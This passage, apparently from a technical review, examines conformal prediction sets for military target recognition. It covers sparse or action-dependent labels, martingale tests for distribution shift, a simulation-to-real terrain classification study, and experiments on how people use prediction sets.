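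*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by dividing the step size by the probability that the label arrives. In the example, an update from an open vehicle counts 1.25 times (1/0.8) and one from a hidden vehicle counts 10 times (1/0.1). The 16 misses on open vehicles and 3 on hidden ones then count as 20 and 30, which add up to the true total of 50.

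This correction requires three things:

- The probability that each label arrives must be known.
- It must be above zero for every vehicle.
- Among vehicles that look the same to the system, the arrival of a label must not depend on what the vehicle really is. If wooden decoys come to light less often than the real tanks they imitate, the correction fails.

The proof averages over which labels happen to arrive, so it limits the expected miss rate, not the rate in every sequence. With labels for a random tenth of vehicles, a target of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.01, the limit on the difference between the expected miss rate and the target is about 100/T after T vehicles, hardly worse than with every label. But chance variation in which vehicles get labels would typically move the actual miss rate by about 3 percentage points over 1,000 vehicles. Dividing each step by the one-in-ten chance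 of a label also makes it ten times as large, so one confirmed miss takes the working miss rate from 0.10 to 0.01. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they predicted Amazon's share price with a tenth of the labels, where the division produced much wider ranges when the step size was large.

*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) tests a related method that also uses prior knowledge of the scores. The task was to locate a device in one of three buildings from radio signals, with labels for 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the cases. Over 2,400 cases, the miss rate approached the 10 per cent target. The proven bound depends on the lowest label probability, so a single kind of vehicle that analysts almost never identify weakens the guarantee for the whole sequence.

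### Labels that depend on the prediction

In practice, the prediction set may determine what anyone learns about the vehicle. ACI requires only feedback on whether the set contained the true label, not the label itself. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) confirms that the ACI rule can meet an average target on any sequence when feedback covers only the selected options. The paper studies how to choose a low-cost group of options that contains at least one success.

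An operator with a closer view might confirm that a vehicle is the truck on the list, but be unable to name a vehicle that matches none of the listed labels. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study this situation, in which the true label becomes known only if the prediction set contains it. Their coverage guarantee assumes i.i.d. data, so it does not allow for a change of season. Wang and Qiao (2024), in *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback*, study a system that receives even less information, because it names a single label and learns only whether that label was right. They aim for coverage within each class.

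Yang and colleagues drop the i.i.d. assumption and allow for an opponent who reacts to earlier sets. Their system chooses from a fixed list of thresholds and learns from the loss each choice would have incurred. If the set at a threshold of 0.58 misses the true label, every lower threshold would have missed it too. If the set contains the true label, the system learns that label and its score, which determine the result for every threshold.

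A theorem by Yang and colleagues bounds the excess miss rate by the system's average regret (how much worse it did than the best single threshold) plus a remainder. But by the paper's definition, one part of the remainder equals the excess miss rate. The inequality therefore guarantees the target miss rate only if that part shrinks over time, and their experiments support this.

The hardest case for target recognition is when the system learns an object's identity only if someone attacks it. Objects that are not attacked then have no chance of being labelled, and weighting cannot correct for this. If the system follows the earlier rule of permitting action only when every label in the set is a lawful target, and investigators always establish what was hit, ACI would control the miss rate among attacked objects. With a step size of 0.01, it allows misses in 10 per cent of attacks plus 11 more.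 That is up to 13 mistaken identifications in the first 20 attacks, all of which could involve civilian objects such as buses or ambulances.

After 12 such mistakes in a row, the working miss rate would fall below zero and every set would list all the labels. The system would then permit no further action and receive no more labels, so it would stay in that state until somebody reset it. The updates would also give no information about coverage for vehicles the system left alone.

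Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, avoid learning from predictions that somebody has acted on. For each case, their system either produces a set and never learns the result, or sends the case to be checked and produces no set. It picks the cases to check at random, so they are representative of the rest. In target recognition, a check could be a second sensor or a patrol, if it reliably identifies the target.

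Each checked case counts as a miss in the guarantee, which is loose unless the sequence is long. With six possible thresholds and 1,000 vehicles, the system checks about 100 vehicles, and its expected coverage is guaranteed to fall no more than 37 percentage points below the chosen level. Reducing that limit to 5 points would take about 400,000 vehicles, of which the system would check about 5,400.

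Actual coverage can be much better than the guarantee. Skalse and colleagues tested the method on requests to a chatbot, which a classifier labelled as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy was 79 per cent on ordinary requests and 59 per cent on 6,404 requests that people or software had reworded to evade detection. With a chosen level of 75 per cent and 64 thresholds, the formula guarantees only about 48 per cent coverage, but the sets contained the correct label 72 per cent of the time, with an average of 2.99 labels per set. ACI produced smaller sets at similar coverage. The difference was surprisingly small, given that ACI used the correct label for every request and the other method used about 5 per cent of them.

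This guarantee assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance. It applies even if an opponent knows the recogniser and the updating method, but not if the opponent changes plans in response to what the system does. For example, a commander who moves vehicles after seeing which ones come under attack breaks the assumption.

### Testing for a change as the labels arrive

Updating the threshold does not tell the operator that conditions have changed. A conformal test martingale is a running measure of evidence against exchangeability, which can raise an alarm. It works like a gambler's fortune in a game that is fair as long as the data are exchangeable, and Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a simple version:

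1. Compute the p-value of each newly labelled image under its true label, using all the labelled images so far. A high score gives a low p-value.
2. Add the image to the list, so that later images are compared with it too.
3. Start with a fortune of 1 and multiply it by (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2) for each new p-value p, where λ is a fixed number between zero and one.
4. Raise the alarm if the fortune reaches a chosen level, such as 20.

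Under exchangeability, and with no tied scores, the p-values are independent and spread almost evenly between zero and one. The multiplier in step 3 then averages no more than one, so the fortune does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches the alarm level of 20, and so raises a false alarm, is at most 5 per cent over the entire period of use, however often somebody checks the result. An alarm level of 100 would reduce this limit to 1 per cent.

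Suppose the system already has 1,000 labelled images, uses λ = 0.8, and snow begins after the third new one:

| New image | Conditions | p-value | Multiplier | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | Clear | 0.35 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| 3 | Clear | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 4 | Snow | 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Snow | 0.10 | 1.53 | 1.45 |
| 6 | Snow | 0.02 | 1.64 | 2.38 |
| 7 | Snow | 0.15 | 1.47 | 3.49 |
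| 8 | Snow | 0.04 | 1.61 | 5.63 |
| 9 | Snow | 0.08 | 1.56 | 8.78 |
| 10 | Snow | 0.03 | 1.63 | 14.29 |
| 11 | Snow | 0.11 | 1.52 | 21.72 |

The alarm comes at the eighth snowy image. No single p-value here would justify an alarm, because a p-value of 0.02 or less occurs about once in 50 images even without any change.

The bound limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the test will detect a real change quickly. While nothing changes, the fortune typically shrinks by about 8 per cent per image, so after 100 images it would be around one six-thousandth. If snow like that in the table then began, the test would need about 26 images to raise the alarm, instead of about seven from a fortune of 1. A team could start a new test every morning to keep the response fast, but each day would then have its own 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that more powerful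 versions of the test exist.

Like ACI, this test can use only labelled images. If only one vehicle in ten is identified, collecting eight labelled snowy images takes about 80 encounters in snow. An engineer could test every image with a score that needs no label, such as one minus the highest class score, but that test would miss the decoys described earlier.

A standard test may also raise the alarm over a change that the engineer has already corrected for. *WATCH* (2025) introduces a weighted version that can test for departures from an expected shift instead of from exchangeability. Its p-value is the total weight of the images that score at least as high as the new one, including the new one itself. In the earlier example with ten weighted calibration images, suppose a new desert image scores 0.65. Only one calibration image scores higher, so the ordinary p-value is 2/11, or 0.18. That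 image also shows desert, and it and the new image each have 20 per cent of the weight, so the weighted p-value is 0.40. More desert images would therefore not raise the alarm by themselves if the weights were right, but a new kind of camouflage might.

An alarm shows that the data no longer fit the assumption, but not what caused the change or whether coverage has fallen. The safest automatic response is to make every set list all the labels, which under the action rule stops the system from permitting any attack. Analysts could then identify a random sample of recent vehicles, use it to measure coverage, and decide whether to recalibrate or retrain the recogniser. A working miss rate that stays near zero under ACI is a reason to do the same, because it means the system meets its average only by listing almost every label.

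## A side-by-side test from simulation to real images

In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) tested the ordinary method, weighting and ACI on one recogniser as its input changed from simulated images to photographs. "SAR" here stands for search and rescue, not radar. The paper appeared at the TRUST-AI (2026) workshop in Bremen, where three reviewers assessed each paper that passed an initial screening.

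The recogniser classified the terrain in front of a walking robot, so its classes were surfaces such as grass and gravel, not weapons. The change of domain still resembles the one that a recogniser trained on synthetic targets would face. In both cases, simulation supplies plenty of labelled images, but the same class looks different through a real sensor. According to *AugCal* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), such differences in appearance are why models trained on synthetic images can be hard to transfer to real ones.

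The shift from simulation to real images was probably milder than it would be in military use. The real images were ordinary camera photographs of a physical copy of the simulated arena, and no one had tried to disguise the gravel.

### The patches and the four methods

For the conformal tests, Argüello Ron and colleagues calibrated on 104 simulated images and tested on 52 other simulated images and 72 photographs. They cut each image into patches of 64 by 64 pixels and kept those in which one terrain class filled at least 80 per cent of the area. This left 16,673 calibration patches, 8,058 simulated test patches and 11,413 real ones.

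The recogniser was a Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network, a design inspired by the brain. It had five output classes: ground, grass, gravel, wood and background. No test patch had background as its true label.

The network was right on 60.4 per cent of the simulated test patches and 58.1 per cent of the real ones, while its average confidence was about 98 or 99 per cent on both. It was therefore already poor at recognition on simulated images, and the change to real ones hardly made it worse. When Argüello Ron and colleagues accounted for the similarity between patches from the same image, the 95 per cent interval for the change in accuracy ran from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.8. They do not state which images the network was trained on.

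All four methods used APS, which adds up class scores from the top down, and took their calibration scores from simulated patches. The temperature-tuned method first divides the network's raw outputs by a fixed number. ACI also received the true label of each real patch after producing its set. The table shows coverage and the average number of labels per set:

| Method | Test patches | 95% target | 90% target | 80% target |
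|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Simulated | 100%, 5.00 labels | 100%, 5.00 labels | 100%, 5.00 labels |
| Split | Real | 100%, 5.00 labels | 100%, 5.00 labels | 100%, 5.00 labels |
| Weighted | Real | 100%, 5.00 labels | 100%, 5.00 labels | 100%, 5.00 labels |
| Temperature-tuned | Simulated | 100%, 5.00 labels | 86.2%, 4.02 labels | 78.8%, 2.59 labels |
| Temperature-tuned | Real | 100%, 5.00 labels | 93.0%, 4.03 labels | 79.4%, 2.53 labels |
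| ACI | Real | 95.7%, 4.22 labels | 90.7%, 3.52 labels | 80.6%, 2.53 labels |

### Why the split sets listed every class

The split sets always contained the true label because they contained every label. Of the calibration scores, 87 per cent lay within one ten-millionth of 1, the highest possible score, and 65 per cent were exactly 1. The threshold for the 80 per cent target is the 13,340th smallest of the 16,673 scores. The scores of exactly 1 begin at about the 5,800th, so this threshold is 1, as are those for the two higher targets. No label can score above 1, so none is excluded.

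This happens whenever the share of calibration scores tied at the maximum is clearly larger than the miss rate. Here the ties came from an overconfident network combined with a version of APS that counts a label's own class score in full. Suppose the network gives grass a class score of 0.99999999 and divides the remainder among the other classes. The patch's nonconformity score is then 0.99999999 if it shows grass, and between that and 1 if it shows gravel. The software stored class scores with too little precision to distinguish 0.99999999 from 1, so a right answer and a wrong one could get the same nonconformity score.

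Argüello Ron and colleagues conclude that the scores caused the failure, not the change of domain. The results on the simulated test patches support this conclusion, because those patches came from the same simulated arena as the calibration patches and their prediction sets also contained five labels every time.

The original APS counts only a random fraction of the label's own class score. This would have spread out the scores of the correctly classified patches, but it probably would not have fixed the method. On the roughly 40 per cent of patches that the network misclassified, the class scores ranked above the true label usually added up to nearly 1 already, so the threshold for an 80 per cent target would still have been very close to 1.

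In the satellite test with sensor noise, overconfidence instead produced sets of about one label. InceptionV3 had been accurate on its calibration images, so its threshold stayed below 1.

Because so many scores are this close together, rounding errors affect the results. Argüello Ron and colleagues found that some running totals exceeded 1 by about one ten-millionth, which made the software drop the last class from some sets. Correcting this changed the coverage of the split and weighted methods by 2 to 9 percentage points and produced the five-label sets in the table.

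### Weights for images that hardly overlap

To estimate the density ratios for the weighted method, Argüello Ron and colleagues trained a second classifier to separate simulated images from real ones. It used six numbers per image, the average and spread of the red, green and blue values. They gave every patch from an image the same weight.

This classifier reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic (AUROC) of 0.999. This means that, given one simulated and one real image chosen at random, it would rate the real one as more likely to be real about 999 times in 1,000. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

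An AUROC that high suggests that the calibration set contained almost nothing with the colours of a real photograph, which leaves little to reweight. The low weights are also evidence of this. Correct density ratios average 1 over the calibration source if that source covers every condition met in use, but here the largest weight was 0.403 and the median was 0.066. A constant factor could lower all the weights harmlessly, but the collection had more real images than simulated ones, which would normally raise them.

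The weighted result still does not show how weighting performs under a change of domain, because the ties would have hidden any effect. Argüello Ron and colleagues calculate that weights in this range could put at most 61 per cent of the total weight below the tied group. The threshold requires 80 per cent or more, so it had to stay among the ties.

### Flattening the scores

Xi, Huang and colleagues proposed the temperature-tuned method in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) to make APS sets smaller. They choose the temperature that brings the threshold closest to the true labels' scores, using images separate from those used to set the final threshold. For one network on ImageNet with a 90 per cent coverage target, this reduced the average set from 9.06 labels to 4.79 without lowering coverage.

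Their best temperatures on ImageNet were between 0.48 and 0.79, and temperatures below 1 make a network more confident. At much lower temperatures, between 0.12 and 0.20, the sets grew again and coverage rose above the target because the smallest class scores had rounded to zero. The terrain network had a similar problem without any tuning.

Argüello Ron and colleagues therefore needed a temperature in the other direction, 12.01. With only two classes, this would turn scores of 0.999999998 and 0.000000002 into about 0.84 and 0.16. The share of calibration scores tied at 1 fell from 83 per cent to about 8 per cent. That is still more than the 5 per cent of misses allowed at the highest target, so the sets for that target still listed every class, but the sets for the other two targets became shorter.

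Although the sets were calibrated on simulated patches, their coverage at the 90 per cent target was too low on simulated patches (86.2 per cent) and too high on real ones (93.0 per cent). Argüello Ron and colleagues put the shortfall on simulated patches at about 11 standard errors, but this treats the patches as independent. When they resampled whole images elsewhere in the paper, the intervals became about three times as wide. If the same widening applied here, the shortfall would be nearly four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

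They also tuned the temperature on the same patches they used to set the threshold. The coverage theorem does not allow this, but fitting one number to 16,673 patches should have little effect on coverage. The paper reports a temperature of 12.01 both for this fit, which minimised set size, and for an ordinary temperature correction, which has a different aim. The two may have been the same fit.

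Another correction, isotonic regression, improved the network itself more. It replaces each class score with the rate at which that class occurred among calibration patches with similar scores, with the constraint that a higher score never maps to a lower rate. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on real patches from 40.3 to 7.1 percentage points, and raised accuracy from 58.1 to 66.7 per cent. Argüello Ron and colleagues did not build prediction sets from the corrected scores, which would have been the natural next test.

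### What ACI's result shows

ACI came within 0.7 points of all three targets, and Argüello Ron and colleagues note that only its sets stayed informative at the 95 per cent target. But ACI's updates keep its average coverage close to the target by construction, even if the network ignores the images. The first 1,000 real patches served as a warm-up. For the remaining 10,413 and a step size of 0.01, the long-run bound by Gibbs and Candès limits the difference between average coverage and target to 0.92, 0.87 and 0.78 points at the three targets. The measured differences were 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 points.

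Halving the step size doubled the differences to 1.5, 1.4 and 1.2 points, as the bound would suggest. The coverage column therefore confirms only that the software followed the rule, so any evidence about the recogniser has to come from the set sizes.

The prediction sets were large, averaging 4.22 labels at the 95 per cent target. Background was never the correct label, so a fixed list of the four terrain classes would have covered every patch with fewer labels and without using a recogniser.

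A lottery makes a fairer comparison at the lower targets. Suppose a system shows either the network's top label or all four terrain classes, choosing between them at random. To match ACI's 90.7 per cent coverage, it would show the top label alone on 22 per cent of patches:

| Target | ACI coverage | Labels per set, ACI | Labels per set, lottery with the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.7% | 4.22 | 3.69 |
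| 90% | 90.7% | 3.52 | 3.33 |
| 80% | 80.6% | 2.53 | 2.61 |

The lottery has an advantage because it leaves out the background label, and ACI's sets would also shrink without it. If the lottery included all five classes, it would need 4.59, 4.11 and 3.15 labels on average, so ACI did better than switching at random between the top label and a full list. This is still a weak result for a method that was given the correct label after every patch.

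The averages probably come from a mixture of full five-label sets and much shorter ones. With a 90 per cent target, each hit raises the working miss rate by 0.001. Because 65 per cent of the calibration scores equal 1, the threshold stays at 1 until the working miss rate passes 0.65, which takes about 550 patches. Sets can leave labels out only after that point. The next miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which may bring back the full sets until about nine hits have cancelled it.

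The reported coverage fits this account. Substituting it into the updating rule gives a final working miss rate of about 0.8 for every target and both step sizes, which places the threshold just inside the group of nearly tied scores. Gibbs and Candès had warned that large swings in the working miss rate can make ACI alternate between very small and very large sets. Here the near-ties would allow even small swings to cause this alternation. This is an inference, because Argüello Ron and colleagues chart the distribution of set sizes in an appendix but not the order in which they occurred.

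They recommend combining an offline temperature adjustment with ACI, and referring a patch for further checks unless its set contains exactly one label. At the 90 per cent target, the sets averaged 3.52 labels out of a possible five, so at most 37 per cent can have had a single label and at least 63 per cent of patches would need checking. At the 95 per cent target, at least 80 per cent would. If 37 per cent of the sets at the 90 per cent target did have one label and the rest listed all five, only the single-label sets could miss the true label, and a quarter of them would.

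ACI also received more than 10,000 real labels, in a row and without delay, that the other methods did not. Zhao and colleagues list intermittent labels among the core difficulties of robotics. A walking robot might learn what the ground is by stepping on it, but a target recogniser has no comparable source of labels. At the 80 per cent target, the temperature-tuned sets covered 79.4 per cent of real patches without using any real labels, and their average length was the same as ACI's.

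### One arena and 72 photographs

The study used a single arena, with 52 simulated and 72 real test images. Argüello Ron and colleagues name the single arena as a limitation and leave other arenas and classifiers to future work. The number of patches makes the test look larger than it was. If resampling whole images makes the intervals three times as wide, the 11,413 real patches provide about as much information as 1,300 independent ones.

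The selection of patches also made the task easier. The conformal tests excluded about 28 per cent of the patches in the real test images because no terrain class filled enough of their area. When Argüello Ron and colleagues included these patches as background, accuracy on real images fell from 58.1 to 41.9 per cent, as would be expected if the network misclassified nearly all of them. A recogniser in the field has to process such patches too, and the reported coverage does not apply to them.

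A second model in the study, a version of YOLO that labels individual pixels, was right on 98.5 per cent of the real pixels that the researchers could score, compared with 54.0 per cent in simulation. But it labelled only 1 per cent of the pixels in the photographs, down from 6 per cent in the simulated images. The paper reports no prediction sets for this model. Sets built only from the pixels it labelled would have left the other 99 per cent without any coverage guarantee.

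## Experiments with people who use prediction sets

A person using a prediction set still has to choose one label or decide that none is certain enough. Coverage does not measure how well people do this, because they can pick a wrong label from a set that contains the right one. Researchers have therefore compared how people label items with and without prediction sets.

The participants in the three main experiments were members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They needed no training because the tasks used everyday photographs and short texts.

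### Conformal sets compared with lists of three

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial and registered their main comparisons in advance. They used the three classifiers described earlier, which identify objects in photographs, emotions in online comments and types of named entity in text. Each task had three groups of 50 people, so 450 took part. One group had no help, one saw the classifier's top three labels, and one saw a conformal set. Everyone could choose any of the task's 10 or 20 labels.

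Participants practised on 20 examples and earned more for accurate answers. They had unlimited time to respond, but in the object task the photograph disappeared after 0.22 seconds. They saw the correct answer after each response.

Both kinds of list came from the same classifier and had similar coverage, which the participants knew. On the test data, the conformal sets contained the right label slightly less often than the lists of three. In the emotion task, for example, their coverage was 91.8 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent for the lists of three. Higher coverage therefore does not explain any advantage of the conformal sets. The screen did not show the classifier's scores or ranking.

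The table gives the effects on accuracy as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between participants:

| Task | Three labels compared with no help | Conformal set compared with no help | Conformal set compared with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Named entities | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

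All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference of 0.3 for objects. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1 per cent of the time with conformal sets and 55.4 per cent with three labels, so an effect of 0.4 corresponded to a gain of 3.7 percentage points. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only in the entity task.

The conformal sets had between 1.7 and 2.5 labels on average, so they gave people fewer wrong labels to choose from. The size of each set also showed how uncertain the classifier was. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain to both differences, but their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

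A follow-up with 50 more people used longer emotion sets, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent. The fall is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. People did about equally well in both versions on sets of the same length, but the version with longer sets had fewer single-label sets, on which people did best.

The trial had no group that saw only one label. This is a serious gap, because in two of the three tasks the classifier's top label was right more often than people in any group. For emotions, it was right 67.2 per cent of the time, 8 percentage points more than people with conformal sets.

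Those people chose a label from the set 92 per cent of the time but were right 59 per cent of the time, so at least 33 per cent of their answers were wrong labels from the set. The sets omitted the right label in about 8 per cent of cases, so in at least a quarter of all cases people picked a wrong label from a set that contained the right one.

The object task went better. People without help were already more accurate than the classifier, and those with conformal sets did better still.

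### When a single suggestion does as well

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included a single-label group. They divided 600 people equally among four displays:

- no suggestion
- the classifier's top label, with its score
- the top ten labels, with their scores
- a conformal set with a 95 per cent coverage target, sorted by score but without showing the scores

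Each person labelled 16 photographs using the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They could reject the suggestions and search the whole list. They took about 20 minutes on average, or more than a minute per photograph, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

Four of the 16 photographs were ordinary. The other 12 had severe artificial blur, snow or frost. None of the calibration images had these distortions, so the 12 photographs were not exchangeable with the calibration images. Half of each kind were easy for the classifier and half were hard.

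Over all the photographs, people were right 41 per cent of the time with no help, 63 per cent with one suggested label, 64 per cent with ten labels and 66 per cent with a conformal set. The set's advantage over a single label was small. People would have been right about 58 per cent of the time if they had always accepted the top label.

On the easy altered photographs, people did best with one label. They were right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85.7 per cent with ten labels and 79.5 per cent with a conformal set. The top label was right for all these photographs, so additional labels could only mislead people. The missing scores may also have disadvantaged the conformal group.

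On hard ordinary photographs with relatively short sets, averaging eight labels, the order was reversed. Accuracy was 74.2 per cent with conformal sets, 64.5 per cent with ten labels and 55.6 per cent with one, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The results for the hard altered photographs were:

| Average set length | Top label right | No suggestion | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
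|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 0 of 10 photographs | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 1 of 10 photographs | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Conformal sets helped a great deal on the photographs in the first row. In the second row, people with sets did about as well as people with no help, and the other two displays made people less accurate. Zhang and colleagues could not explain why unaided people did so well there.

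The one-label column also shows how a single wrong suggestion affects people's accuracy. In the first row, the suggestion was always wrong, and people who saw it were about 7 percentage points less accurate than people with no help. In the second row, it was wrong nine times in ten, and the difference was about 11 points. These people had plenty of time and could reject the suggestion. An operator who sees a wrong single-label set is in a similar position, but probably has less time.

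The experiment does not test what happens when coverage fails. The sets still contained the right label for 18 of the 20 hard altered photographs, because they had grown to dozens of labels. With other selections of altered photographs, Zhang and colleagues found coverage of around 80 per cent. Some networks keep producing sets of about one label even as the images get worse, as the satellite test with sensor noise showed. People using such a network would see much the same display as the one-label group.

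Participants did not seem to notice which display helped them most. At the end, they were willing to pay an average of $1.78 to use conformal sets again, $1.84 for ten labels and $1.70 for a single label. This is a reason to choose a display by measuring performance instead of asking operators which one they like.

### Having to choose from the set

An operator who may choose a label outside the prediction set can correct a set that omits the right label, but can also reject a set that contains it. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people do better when they must choose from the set.

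In one study, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs distorted with noise. The photographs belonged to 16 categories, such as boat, truck and dog. People were right 76.0 per cent of the time on their own, and the classifier was right 84.8 per cent.

In the strict version, people had to choose a label from the set. The lenient version added the option "Other", which let them choose a label outside the set. In both versions, people could choose from all 16 labels if the set was empty. The researchers tested every set the classifier could produce for each photograph as the miss rate changed, so they could compare the two versions at every miss rate.

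People were more accurate with the strict version at every miss rate at which the system was competitive. In the lenient version, they found the right answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. This comparison does not isolate the effect of "Other", because people can also choose a wrong label from the set in the strict version.

If no sets are empty, accuracy in the strict version is

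coverage × the share of right choices when the set contains the right label.

With 95 per cent coverage, people must choose correctly from at least 80 per cent of the sets that contain the right label to match their unaided accuracy of 76 per cent, and from about 89 per cent to match the classifier. Smaller sets make the choice easier but omit the right label more often. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that, when the set contained the right label, people did better with smaller sets on all but the easiest photographs.

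A distribution shift is especially dangerous in the strict version because, by the formula, people's accuracy cannot exceed the sets' coverage. If coverage falls to 60 per cent, people can be right at most 60 per cent of the time, although they might have reached 76 per cent on their own. The experiment used calibration and test photographs from the same collection, where the sets omitted the right label rarely enough for the restriction to help. It does not show that the restriction would still help if such omissions were common.

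### Mistakes that the system causes

A system can raise average accuracy and still cause errors in cases people would have got right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and show how to limit it in the strict version.

Suppose that unaided operators identify 760 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, and that forced choice raises this to 840. The system might have corrected 100 mistakes and caused 20 new ones, which is a harm rate of 2 per cent. If the 100 corrected mistakes were confusions between two kinds of tank and the 20 new ones were ambulances labelled as military trucks, the system could make outcomes worse despite raising accuracy. Straitouri and colleagues count all errors as equally harmful and acknowledge this as a limitation.

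The estimate of harm relies on the assumption that removing wrong labels from a set never makes a person miss a right label that is still in it. Under this assumption, the system causes harm only when the set omits the right label and the person would have chosen it unaided. An engineer can count such cases in advance using calibration images that people have labelled without help.

The engineer then chooses a threshold with conformal risk control, which the British satellite project used to limit missed objects. For example, with 99 calibration images and a harm limit of 5 per cent, the sets can omit the correct label for at most four of the images that a person labelled correctly. The limit requires the images to be exchangeable and new human judgements to come from the same source as those in the calibration data.

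Nobody can check the assumption directly, because the same person cannot judge the same image for the first time with two different prediction sets. A weaker version, which concerns only average accuracy, can be tested, but the upper and lower bounds on harm that it gives are often far apart.

Straitouri and colleagues applied this to the noisy photographs with five classifiers. Every threshold that removed any labels caused some harm. The threshold with the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1 per cent, so keeping this kind of mistake rare meant giving up some accuracy.

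A strict version for target recognition would need a choice such as "none of these" or "cannot tell". Without one, the set {tank} would leave the operator nothing to decide, and an operator who recognised a fire engine could not record it. Adding this choice would restore some of the freedom that made people less accurate in the lenient version. But it would let operators withhold an identification without naming another vehicle, an option the experiment did not test.

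### Sets or probabilities

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), Hullman, Wu and colleagues question whether prediction sets are the right kind of information for decisions. They point out that neither a set nor its coverage rate shows which labels in the set are more likely. A calibrated probability for each label would let a person weigh the possible outcomes of each action.

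Suppose, purely for illustration, that attacking a bus has a cost of 100, leaving a tank alone has a cost of 10, and a correct decision has no cost. Two images both have the set {tank, bus}, but different probabilities:

| Probability of tank | Expected cost of attacking | Expected cost of holding back | Lower expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 9.5 | Attacking |
| 60% | 40 | 6 | Holding back |

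A person who wanted the lowest average cost would treat the two images differently, but the identical sets give no reason to do so.

People may treat coverage as the probability that a particular set contains the correct label. Hullman and colleagues describe a decision maker who, given 95 per cent coverage, divides 95 per cent of the probability among the labels in the set, according to how common each is, and 5 per cent among the rest. With a 90 per cent target and a single-label set, a person reasoning this way would be 90 per cent confident in the label, but only about 82 per cent of such labels were correct in the hypersonic vehicle test.

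People did better with conformal sets than with three labels in all three tasks that Cresswell and colleagues tested, even though they saw no ranking or probabilities. But neither that trial nor the one by Zhang and colleagues compared conformal sets with recalibrated probabilities, so these gains do not show that sets are the better choice.

Decision theory gives a second answer for people who care most about avoiding bad outcomes. They can find each action's largest possible loss across the labels in the set, then choose the action for which that loss is smallest. For {tank, bus}, attacking could lead to a loss of 100 and holding back to a loss of 10, so the rule is to hold back. For {tank}, attacking leads to no loss if the set contains the true label, so the rule permits it. With these losses, the rule matches the earlier one of acting only if every label in the set is a lawful target.

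According to Hullman and colleagues, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) proved that this is the best strategy for a cautious decision maker who knows only the set and its coverage, and who wants the lowest limit that losses will exceed no more often than the miss rate allows. The result holds for miss rates up to a half.

This makes sets a reasonable basis for a cautious rule, but it doesn't account for how bad the outcome is when the set omits the true class. If the set is {tank} and the vehicle is a bus, the cautious rule permits an attack with a loss of 100. The theorem also applies only if the stated coverage is correct, and a distribution shift can make it incorrect.

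Probabilities have the same weakness, because engineers usually correct them with labelled cases and the correction may fail on images from elsewhere. Hullman and colleagues also note that the amount of data needed to fully calibrate probabilities for every class grows exponentially with the number of classes. This is a strong argument for prediction sets with 1,000 classes, but a much weaker one with four.

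Operators may also have information that the recogniser lacks, such as a radio report that a medical convoy is due on the road. A probability calibrated on images alone would then be wrong given everything the operator knows. Hullman and colleagues show that trusting such a probability over private information can lead to worse decisions. A set lets operators apply what they know, but this helps only if they do so and the right label is in the set or can still be chosen.

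They also object to judging decisions by accuracy, the main measure in all the experiments above. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, and it counts a sensible decision as wrong if an unlikely outcome occurs. An experiment on targeting would need to give some mistakes more weight than others.

### Uneven help across classes

In the object task, Cresswell and colleagues compared unaided people, the classifier and people given conformal sets on each of the 20 classes. The classifier's accuracy varied more between classes (standard deviation 13.4 percentage points) than people's did (7.8 points).

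The classifier did badly on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people with conformal sets tended to do worse on these classes than people with no help. On classes where the classifier was better than people, such as backpacks, candles and sandals, the sets tended to help. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not test it statistically, so it is only suggestive.

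If the pattern holds for vehicles, prediction sets could make operators better at recognising common tanks and worse at recognising ambulances. A separate threshold for each class could equalise coverage, but probably by adding "ambulance" to many more sets. People tend to do worse with larger sets, so equal coverage may not lead to equal accuracy.

### From volunteers to operators

Military operators differ from these volunteers in ways that could change the results in either direction. An image analyst with years of practice may spot a wrong label that a volunteer would accept, but may also have learned to trust a system that was right for months. No participant used a system for more than one short session, so the experiments do not show how trust builds or how quickly people notice that coverage has fallen.

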